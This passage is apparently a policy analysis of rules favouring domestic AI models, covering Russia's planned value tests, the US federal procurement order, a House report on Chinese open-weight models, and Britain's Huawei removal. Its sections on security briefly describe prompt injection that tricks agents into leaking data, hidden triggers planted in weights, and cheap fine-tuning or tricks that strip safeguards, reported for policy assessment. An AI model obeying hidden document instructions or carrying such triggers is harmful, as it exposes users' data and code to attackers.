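Developers don't have to seek a status, and models without one remain legal. Developers that obtain one gain access to government data for training, priority for state support and, according to sl.legal, permission to train on copyrighted works without the owners' consent under certain conditions. A small developer that refuses to adopt the required values would have to compete without these benefits.

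### Testing for traditional values

The government has not yet adopted the decrees that would put the statuses into practice. The digital ministry published drafts for public comment in late November 2026 and wants the main provisions to take effect on 1 March 2027. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) ("The digital ministry has drafted rules for regulating and developing AI in Russia") sets out the proposed procedure:

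1. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences tests the model against Russian law and the "cultural context".
2. The developer takes the institute's report to the ministry and applies for a status.
3. The ministry checks the documents and seeks the agreement of the security agencies.
4. A government commission on digital development makes the decision.
5. The ministry enters the model in a register, which should be open to the public.

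According to the newspaper report that Kuteynikov and Popovets cite, the plan in August was for accredited laboratories to do the testing and the ministry to decide. The November drafts replace the laboratories with a single institute and give the final decision to a commission.

The broadcaster TV Rain described the test in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России* (2026) ("The digital ministry has drafted rules for checking AI models in Russia"). Developers would disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters and give the institute unlimited access to its programming interface. The institute would compare the model's answers with reference answers, partly by using other AI models as judges. It would update and publish the test questions no more than once a year, and the federal budget would fund the work.

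A 2022 presidential decree lists the values, which include patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Turning such a list into reference answers requires many more value judgments. For example, the institute would have to decide whether a model should encourage a woman to stay in an unhappy marriage. Every developer seeking a status would then have a reason to follow that decision.

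This design could make models more alike than the Chinese one does, because Russian developers would all face the same questions and could train their models on the published answers. Chinese developers write their own questions and replace them every month. The judge models could add to the effect if they favour answers that resemble their own, as the judges in Kim and colleagues' tests did. But publication would also let outsiders see exactly which values the state requires. Models could still differ on everything the test leaves out, and how alike they become will depend largely on the pass mark.

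According to TV Rain, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, defended such control by warning that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests them to people, and said that Russia should control the behaviour of its own models. His argument is much like the critics' own, since the same warning applies to a handful of domestic models that all learned from the same reference answers.

### Chinese weights under Russian labels

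Four companies lead the development of large models in Russia, and Kuteynikov and Popovets traced where their models came from.

| Developer | Model | Foreign ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Sber | GigaChat | Sber says it trains the model from scratch, on an architecture modelled on DeepSeek's |
| Yandex | YandexGPT 5 Pro | Yandex used the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B |
| T-Bank | T-Pro and T-Lite | T-Bank built them on successive generations of Qwen |
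| MTS | Cotype | MTS built it on successive generations of Qwen |

Three of the four have therefore used weights from one Chinese company, Alibaba. The fourth has borrowed a Chinese design, and its latest version processes text in a way that resembles Qwen's. Sharing a design is probably a weaker link than sharing weights, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't negligible.

All of these count as domestic models, and the draft rules would let the Qwen-based ones apply for national status. Prime's *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026) ("The digital ministry has drafted documents on regulating AI models in Russia") reports that the ministry would require the developer to control the model's essential characteristics and be free to retrain it, even if this changes what the model does. Anyone who downloads Qwen under an open licence can retrain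 it. The condition protects Russia against Alibaba withdrawing permission, but it doesn't require developers to remove faults or biases that came with the weights.

The values test probably wouldn't find them all either, because it looks for conflicts with Russian law and values. A Qwen-based model that described detention camps in Xinjiang as training centres would repeat Beijing's position without conflicting with any traditional Russian value. An attack that defeats Qwen's safeguards might also work on several Russian models, and questions about patriotism would not reveal this. How much of Qwen remains in each model depends on how extensively the Russian company retrained it. The best way to find out would be to test how often these models make the same errors as Qwen.

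Shared pressures from ownership may also make the models more alike. Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that all four developers depend on the state for licences, contracts and goodwill. Sber is a state-controlled bank, and Yandex and T-Bank were sold to buyers acceptable to the government. Even without a test, none of the four has much to gain by releasing a model that contradicts the Kremlin.

### What Russia may reserve for domestic models

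An earlier plan for Russia's law would have gone further than the statuses, with a general ban on foreign models and domestic ones in every information system. Кодачигов reported in June that the final draft dropped both measures, so Russia does not have a closed list.

The government can, however, reserve particular uses for sovereign or national models. Interfax gives government information systems as an example of the "sensitive" areas this power is meant for. Officials told the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that they planned to introduce domestic models first in important parts of critical infrastructure (Капранов, *Правительство предложило критерии национального и суверенного ИИ*, "The government has proposed criteria for national and sovereign AI", 2026). The law leaves the list of uses to later decisions, so the list could stay short or grow to cover much of the economy without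 another vote in parliament.

If an organisation is already using a foreign model in a reserved sector on 1 March 2027, it may keep the model there until 1 September 2032, provided that it processes and stores the data in Russia. This gives organisations a reason to install a foreign model before March 2027. The data requirement also favours open-weight models, which they can run on Russian computers, over services such as ChatGPT, which run abroad. The transition may therefore increase the use of Qwen and DeepSeek for several years.

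Reserving sectors for domestic models could leave users with weaker tools. Kuteynikov and Popovets found that the main domestic models ranked well outside the top ten on Russian-language leaderboards. Firm.One warns that few companies can afford to build large models, and that if the government also reserves markets for those with official status, the competition authority may come to treat them as dominant. The firm is advising companies on their legal exposure, but the same barriers to entry would also limit the number of independent models.

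### A condition on what US agencies buy

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that a model should be nonpartisan and its developer should not deliberately build in ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them.

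That last exception lets a developer comply by publishing the model's instructions, specifications or test results instead of changing its answers. The order also tells officials to avoid prescribing too much and to leave room for different approaches. There is no state question bank, pass mark or register of approved models. In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office asked agencies to obtain documents such as the developer's usage policy and a description of the model, along with a way for users to report bad answers.

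The order's examples are less neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not promote and criticizes an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, but it gives no example of bias in the other direction. A company that wants government work might reasonably conclude that officials will look harder for some biases than for others. If an agency cancels a contract over a breach that the company has failed to fix, the company has to pay for removing the model, which could be expensive.

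Still, a condition on government purchases leaves citizens much freer than an approval test for services offered to the public. If the government refuses to buy a model, its developer can still sell it to everyone else, and an official who uses a compliant model at work can use a different one at home. Governments also have a stronger claim to control the output of their own tools than that of private ones. A tax office, for instance, may reasonably want its chatbot to avoid party politics.

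The condition could reach citizens indirectly if developers gave all their customers the version made for the government. A separate government version costs money to train and test, so a developer may prefer to apply the government's requirements to everybody if they would annoy few other customers. The disclosure route weakens this incentive, since publishing a document costs far less than retraining a model. Finding out whether this happens would require testing the same companies' public models before and after they signed federal contracts.

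The order also makes no distinction by nationality. The House committees' proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work would add one, and it would reduce the choice of models even if the remaining developers all held different values.

### The three cases compared

| | Number of developers | Similarity of required values | Sharing of base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Large, with 1,245 filed services, though some companies file several | High, with 31 common risks and fixed refusal rates | Unknown among filed services, and certain for the 955 registered applications |
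| Russia | Four main developers, none with a status yet | Potentially very high, with one institute and one set of published questions | High, with three of the four using Qwen weights |
| US federal purchasing | No fixed limit | Low on paper, since developers can disclose their choices | Low among the leading developers, which train their own base models |

A regulator who looked only at the first column would rank China as the most diverse. But on values, China has the strongest case of actual harm, because its test is in force and applies to the services most people use. Blocking American chatbots also removes models that, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, refused far fewer political requests set in China.

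Critics have much less evidence against the US order. Leading American developers' models already differ in their values, as Buyl and colleagues found for Grok and Gemini, and the order permits those differences if developers disclose them. A future administration could enforce the same text more strictly, but a developer who disagreed could still turn down the contract.

Russia depended on Qwen before the law existed, so the law did not cause that dependence. The law's future effects depend on which status the government favours. If the government reserves a sector for sovereign models, it will reward developers who train from scratch, which could eventually give the country models with different faults. Currently, GigaChat may be the only one of the four main models that could qualify, which would leave the sector with a single model and an effective number of 1.

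If the government also admits national models, users can choose from more companies but gain much less protection than the number of companies suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of the three Qwen-based models have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and 0.4 with GigaChat's. The average correlation across the six pairs is then 0.55, so the effective number of models is 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.55) = 1.51. Adding a fifth model built on Qwen would leave this number at 1.51. Adding a foreign model instead, with a correlation of 0.4 with each of the four, would raise it to 1.69.

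## The security case against foreign and open-weight models

A foreign model may protect a country against faults its domestic models share and still be too dangerous to allow. In the United States, the fullest public case against Chinese models is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which two House committees published on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. It has a classified annex, so the committees may have unpublished evidence.

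### Three companies and five findings

The committees studied three American companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. Both companies said they had not paid the Chinese developers.

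Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere is American, so a US rule based only on the seller's nationality would admit Composer 2 as a domestic model.

The committees reached five main findings:

1. American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
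2. Companies choose these models for their cost, adaptability and near-leading performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and quality.
3. Much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from copying American models, and American firms sell them training data.
4. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for some uses.
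5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the figures behind the first two findings. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a company may download a model and never run it, or download it once and serve millions of people.

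The third finding relies on an advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued on 8 September. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from American models since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling this distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

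The number of tokens doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained from American ones. Developers typically pre-train large models on trillions of tokens, so the copied answers probably matter most in post-training, where a few good examples can have a large effect. The copying harms American developers rather than the companies that use the copies, and better fraud detection and penalties for the copiers would address it directly. Banning use of the models might make copying less profitable, although Airbnb and DoorDash weren't paying the copiers.

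### What the committees would forbid

The committees made 12 recommendations, which the House Homeland Security Committee groups under five aims: build an American alternative, find out which models companies are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying, and set lasting rules with allies. The proposed bans would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver. They would also keep these models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

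These bans cover procurement and particular sectors, and are much less restrictive than a closed list. A private person could still download Qwen, and Airbnb could still use it to answer guests. The committees also recommend measures that would give buyers more information or more choice: an American programme for open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product and where they came from.

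A government that wanted to restrict citizens too would need a stronger argument. It could point to five risks, but a narrower measure exists for each.

| Risk | Does running the weights locally remove it? | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to foreign servers | Mostly | Require local hosting |
| Hidden behaviour in the weights | No | Disclose the base model, test it, and limit it in sensitive sectors |
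| Slanted content | No | Publish test results and keep a second model available |
| Misuse of freely available capability | No, because attackers can run the weights too | Have hosting companies watch for attacks, and help defenders first |
| Withdrawal of supply | Partly, because a downloaded copy works but gets no updates | Keep a second supplier under another government |

### Data sent to foreign servers

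The Chinese authorities can gain access to the questions people ask a chatbot that runs in China, but a company avoids this if it hosts the model's weights in its own country. According to IANS, the committees accept that a model on American servers is much less likely to send users' data directly to China. A rule about where companies process data would therefore block the danger from chatbots that run in China while still allowing Airbnb's arrangement.

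Local hosting doesn't prevent every leak. Weights can't open an internet connection, but the software around them can, and companies increasingly let models act as agents that read documents and send email. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that trick the agent into sending out private data. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 against such attacks in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. The model also withstood more rounds of custom-made attacks than other open-weight models did, but fewer than closed American models did.

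An agent built on a model from any country can leak data in this way, so companies need to limit what their agents can connect to. The Chinese military evidently recognizes the risk, since the House committees found a military project that would run four Chinese developers' models on an isolated network with no internet access.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

A model can do well in tests and still fail on particular inputs. Someone may have trained it to write a security flaw into a program whenever a certain phrase appears, or the fault may be an accident of training. Either way, the fault is in the weights, so moving the model to an American server doesn't remove it.

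The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This finding doesn't show that anyone planted the flaw. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* reports that the chairmen blamed "ideological conditioning" in their April letter to Airbnb. By that explanation, training a model to avoid certain subjects also made it worse at unrelated tasks.

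Random testing often misses rare faults. If a fault appears in a fraction *f* of requests, a test of *n* random requests finds it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Suppose the fault appears once in 100,000 requests. A test of 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of finding it, but an assistant with 80,000 exchanges a day, like Airbnb's, would show it on more than half of all days. Testers would need about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of finding it. A planted trigger is even harder to find, since a random test may never include a phrase known only to the person who planted it.

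Testers can improve their chances by choosing which requests to send. They could ask for the same program twice, once with a mention of Tibet and once without, and compare the flaws. Liu and colleagues used this method, changing only the place named in a request. Companies can also check the output directly. For example, a bank can scan all AI-written code for security flaws, whichever model wrote it.

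Buyers, however, need to know which base model they are using to choose the right tests. Cursor's customers had little reason to check Composer 2 for the faults of Moonshot's model until an outsider identified it as the base. An AI bill of materials would have shown them the base model. It would also help in Russia, where models labeled as domestic can contain Qwen weights.

The case for excluding foreign models is strongest for systems such as power station controls, where a single hidden fault could be disastrous and no feasible amount of testing would be enough. A domestic developer is less likely to have planted such a fault for a hostile state. But domestic models can have accidental faults too, so operators would still need safeguards that don't depend on the model.

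### Slanted content

The evidence is stronger for slanted content than for planted faults. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused most political requests set in China, and Yang and colleagues found that newer Qwen models more often repeated the government's account. Hosting the models locally doesn't change what they learned in training.

How much a model's slant matters depends on its use. A model that answers schoolchildren's history questions might need to describe the Tiananmen protests every week, while one that summarises complaints about a holiday flat will seldom need to. A government could therefore keep a slanted model out of its schools and public information services while still allowing anyone to use it for accounting.

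A ban also does the most harm here, because people can detect a slant by comparing answers from models with different backgrounds, and a country that admits only domestic models makes that comparison harder. A Chinese model may be a poor guide to Xinjiang but a useful check on an American model's account of American foreign policy. A model's nationality is also an imperfect test of slant, since the Chinese model GLM 5.2 relayed 92% of the claims critical of China in Quelle and colleagues' experiment.

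Official testing could help if the government published the results without setting a pass mark. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered capability, security and safeguards, but not political content. If the agency added political questions, buyers could see how a model answers them and decide for themselves. If the government set a pass mark for those answers, it would be deciding which views models may express, as China already does through its standard.

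### Misuse of freely available capability

Criminals can download open weights as easily as anyone else, and the best Chinese models are becoming useful for attacking computers. CAISI measures this ability with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and its score is the percentage of milestones it reaches.

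| Model | Developer's country | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | China | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | United States | 57.2% |

The Kimi score comes from a later test in which GLM-5.2 scored 24%, so small differences in the table mean little. The testers also switched off the American developers' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full capabilities.

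CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi finished in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through, so the result applies only to small, weakly defended systems.

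The Chinese models' safeguards did little to prevent such attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks on which CAISI tested its safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports the House committees' estimate that $4,400 of further training was enough to cut the refusal rate of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

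The gap between Chinese and American models is also closing. In April 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models overall. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on 70 narrow computer security tasks. In 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had followed by September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks by itself, much like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others reached similar conclusions. CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. The security firm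 Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The harm may already have begun. The House committees cite public reports of a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

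This is the best documented of the five risks, but it does little to justify restricting citizens. The attacker in South Korea was already breaking the law, and a ban on DeepSeek would only have added another offence. A ban could make casual misuse harder by removing the models from domestic hosting services, since the largest models need expensive computers. But hosting companies could instead watch for attacks and cut off the customers responsible.

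A ban would also take the models away from people who defend computer systems. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders and report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Security experts Niels Provos and Saif Khan have argued that restricting American models without a plan for comparable open ones leaves distribution to Beijing and holds back American defenders, according to SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*.

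### Withdrawal of supply

The Chinese government could slow the spread of these capabilities by stopping developers from publishing their weights, but this would also cut off foreign companies that rely on them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the export limits Beijing was considering in July covered open-weight models as well as other AI technology.

The United States had already cut off access once, with the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for all customers for 18 days. Customers had no copy of the model to run themselves because Anthropic keeps its weights private. If other companies need as long as DoorDash did to replace a deeply embedded model, some of Anthropic's customers would have had no substitute for all 18 days.

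Both events support the case for domestic capacity. A country with its own developers can keep its hospitals and ministries running when the US or Chinese government cuts off access, even if the domestic models are somewhat worse.

But the June order also cut Americans off from American models. Buying from a domestic company didn't protect them, because their own government issued the order. A country that allows only domestic models exposes everyone in it to the same risk from its government, and to any fault that forces its few developers to suspend their services.

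Suppose each of two governments has a 10% chance of cutting off its developers' models in a given year. A hospital that relies on a model from one of those countries has a 10% chance of losing it that year. If the hospital also has a model from the other country ready to use, its chance of losing both is 1%, provided the two governments decide independently. A second supplier in the same country would help much less, since one order could stop both. But the governments may not decide independently. Uren reported that Washington and Beijing were both preparing to rein in open-weight models that month, and one government might retaliate against the other.

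A downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps working after a cut-off, but it becomes outdated. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and by September GLM-5.3 was far better at building attacks, so a hospital that could not update its model would soon face attackers with newer ones. Developers can also change the terms for later versions. The House committees note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

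The committees conclude that companies should move away from Chinese models early, while replacing them is still cheap, and they cite the cost of removing Huawei's telecoms equipment. This is a sound reason not to build a power grid around one foreign model, but a weaker reason to forbid a company to keep that model as a backup, because a ban guarantees the loss of supply that the company fears. A government could instead require important services to show that they can switch models within a set time. DoorDash could already meet such a rule for most of its uses, though perhaps not for the one that would take six months to switch.

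### Competition and price

Critics of restrictions point out that Chinese open-weight models give users more choice and keep prices down. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in *Two Loops* (2026) that most Chinese developers publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for advanced products. China's state-run press, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, makes the same argument. In the Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts warned that pressure on DoorDash would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

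*House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, quotes a July letter to DoorDash in which the committees' chairmen accept that Chinese models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more customisation. Six Chinese models also rank above the best American open-weight model. If Washington banned those six, companies that wanted to run a model on their own machines would have fewer good options.

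Some of those companies would probably turn to closed models from a few large American developers, which could mean buying from a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, sell access to the models that programming tools need, and they also sell tools that compete with Anysphere's Cursor. Building on Moonshot's weights let Anysphere offer its own model without buying from these rivals or paying to pre-train one. A ban would remove that option unless another open-weight model were good enough.

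The committees reply that the low prices may not last. They say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing power, and that American developers struggle to match their prices. If those prices drive other open-weight developers out of business, users could end up with fewer suppliers than they have now. The danger is plausible, but the committees' proposal for an American open-weight programme would address it by adding models to the market. If the programme produced good models, companies would have less reason to choose Chinese ones, and a ban would cost them less. If a government banned Chinese models first, companies would have to wait for replacements that might arrive late or never.

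### Bills in Congress

The committees' recommendations have no legal force, and most of the proposals before Congress wouldn't affect private use. SecurityWeek reported that a 2025 bill would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The committees were still recommending a federal ban in November 2026, which suggests that the bill had not become law. The September bill to promote American open models, described by The Star, wouldn't restrict private use either.

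The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, went much further than other proposals. It would prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China, and its wording is broad enough that it could make it illegal for a private person to download DeepSeek. This would make US restrictions among the strictest, and stricter than those of China, whose filing rules don't stop people from running foreign weights at home.

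The administration can also add companies to the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them. In July, Uren expected it to add some Chinese technology companies. Z.ai is already on the list, but Americans still download its models.

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters of a ban would have to reintroduce their bills.

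## Telecoms: excluding Huawei and depending on fewer suppliers

The House committees pointed to the cost of removing Huawei's equipment as a reason to give up Chinese models early. Governments began excluding Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from telecoms networks more than a decade ago, so their experience now shows how long removal takes and how it affects the choice of suppliers.

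### The American removal programme

In February 2011, Huawei published an open letter to the US government that denied its equipment was a security risk and asked for a full investigation. This led to the House Intelligence Committee's *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues Posed by Chinese Telecommunications* (2012). The committee advised American companies not to buy network equipment from Huawei or ZTE (Pennington, *US panel*, 2012). It also wanted regulators to block the two firms' mergers and acquisitions in the United States and the government to keep their components out of its computer systems.

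Under a 2019 law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pays carriers to remove and replace the equipment. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, 38% of that amount, and in December 2024 let the FCC borrow the other $3.08 billion. The FCC has since repaid the loan with money from a sale of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

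By 15 June 2026, carriers had certified that the work was complete in 53 of the main group's 126 projects, up from 13 in December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress*, 2026). Most of the carriers that missed the May 2026 deadline got extensions, and one, Level 3, has until May 2027. In their latest updates to the FCC, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% were short of workers, and the same share blamed the weather.

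Each carrier in this main group had at most two million customers when it applied. Nearly fourteen years after the committee's warning, more than half of their projects still lacked a certificate of completion.

### Britain's decision and its deadlines

Britain at first limited Huawei rather than banning it. In January 2020, the government excluded the company from the core of 5G networks, which controls connections and routes traffic. It also capped Huawei's share of the access network, which links phones to the core, at 35%. In May, new US sanctions cut Huawei off from products made with American chip technology. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, concluded that Huawei would have to switch to components that the NCSC could not trust.

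In July 2020, ministers therefore banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020). The immediate cause was a change in Huawei's supply chain. The government did not announce finding a planted fault in the equipment.

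The UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) made the order legally binding on 35 operators. It also moved the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from core networks from January to December 2023, because a few operators might otherwise have had to cut off customers. BT, one of the largest operators, missed the later deadline, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024). BT told TechRadar that it still expected to remove the equipment from its access network by 2027 (*BT reportedly misses deadline to ditch Huawei kit*).

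It is hard to tell whether Britain will meet the final deadline. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reported in January that the work was taking longer than expected. When a member of the public asked the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, which operators had broken the rules, Ofcom replied that it held no list of them and that the ministry would have one (*Freedom of Information request*, Ofcom, 2026).

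The European Union is at an earlier stage. GSMA Intelligence expects removing Huawei and ZTE equipment to cost up to $46 billion, about three times the European Commission's estimate (Huang, 2026, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official estimates*). GSMA Intelligence belongs to the mobile operators' trade body, so it has a reason to estimate high. By September, member states were considering a slower timetable that would take account of normal replacement cycles and the availability of alternatives (Musset, 2026, *5G : les opérateurs européens pourraient gagner du temps pour remplacer les équipements*, "5G: European operators could gain time to replace equipment").

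### A test centre inside Huawei

For ten years before the ban, Britain tried testing Huawei's equipment instead. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. From 2014, an oversight board reported on its work each year. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

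In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment. Its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) gave "only limited assurance" of this, and its *Annual Report 2019* explains why in detail. HCSEC had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and evaluated 39 products that year.

The centre's staff could not be sure they were inspecting the same software that the equipment ran. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build process turns it into the machine code that runs on the equipment. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the centre could not reliably reproduce the machine code from the source code. Finding no flaws in the source code would therefore have proved little about the equipment in British networks.

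The source code was also poor. The centre compared two versions of software for a 4G base station, the equipment that exchanges radio signals with phones. The older version contained 70 full copies and 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from many different releases. Anyone fixing a flaw in one copy would have had to find and fix the others too. The newer version had 6 full and 17 partial copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

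Huawei had rules against using commands that can write data outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers commonly use such writes to take over a machine. In one part of the base station's software, about 11% of direct calls to one family of copying commands still used unsafe versions. Some code gave an unsafe command a safe command's name. The board suspected that developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

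The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. They were ordinary engineering failures, which attackers from any country could exploit.

### What testing achieved

In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, who learned far more about Huawei's equipment than they would have under a simple ban. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020. It also supplied eight software builds that the centre could match to their source code.

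But the centre kept finding new faults of the same kind, and the board saw no overall improvement in quality that year. British officials had first demanded proper control of software versions in 2010. In 2018, Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board had seen no detailed plan by its next report. Testing let Britain find and repair individual faults, but didn't give it enough influence to change how a foreign company wrote its software.

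The reports also can't show that the replacements are safer, because the centre tested only Huawei's products. It didn't count the copies of OpenSSL in Ericsson's or Nokia's code.

Testing also depended on a stable product and a cooperative owner. American sanctions slowed the centre's work and forced Huawei to move it into a separate company. The sanctions also changed the components of future equipment, so earlier findings were a poor guide to it. According to the 2021 report, a contractual dispute had also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

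Testing an open-weight AI model would avoid the problem of matching source code to machine code. An inspector and a hospital can each compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file, and if the fingerprints match, they have the same model. However, weights are much harder to inspect than source code. The centre could search Huawei's code for copies of OpenSSL, but no similar search will reliably find a hidden trigger or a political slant in billions of numbers, so inspectors have to rely mainly on the model's behaviour.

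### Two suppliers instead of three

In July 2019, a year before the ban, the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee warned against leaving too few suppliers. Its *Statement on 5G suppliers* noted that only Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei could supply Britain's 5G networks. Excluding Huawei would make operators more dependent on the other two and weaken the competition that pushes suppliers to improve security. The committee endorsed the NCSC's view that a third supplier could make the whole network safer, even if that supplier raised security concerns and needed stricter controls. It added that Russia had attacked British networks without having any equipment in them.

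A simple model shows how much worse the third supplier could be. Suppose three suppliers each run a third of the network and fail independently. Two of them have a probability *p* of failing in a given year, and the third has a probability *q*. If damage grows with the square of the share of the network that fails, the expected damage is

(2*p* + *q* + 2*p*² + 4*pq*) / 9.

If the government excludes the third supplier and the other two split the network equally, the expected damage is (*p* + *p*²) / 2. With *p* = 1%, expected damage is the same with or without the third supplier when *q* is about 2.4%. Keeping the third supplier therefore reduces expected damage unless it is more than about 2.4 times as likely to fail as each of the others. Britain's 35% cap would have produced roughly this three-way split if Huawei had reached it.

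The model covers only accidents. A hostile state could choose the worst moment for sabotage, and it needs equipment from only one supplier to spy on calls. The committee also thought that technical advice could not settle the question, because Britain needed its closest intelligence partners, including the United States and Australia, to be able to trust its decisions. The committee urged the next prime minister to decide quickly but did not say whether to exclude Huawei.

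After the ban, the NCSC warned that having only two suppliers in all the national mobile networks made them less resilient and less secure, according to SCL's *UK’s reliance on two vendors poses risks to 5G network resilience*. The government published a strategy in November 2020 to bring in more suppliers. Three months later, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that the strategy had come too late to prevent dependence on two companies and would, as the government admitted, take years to work.

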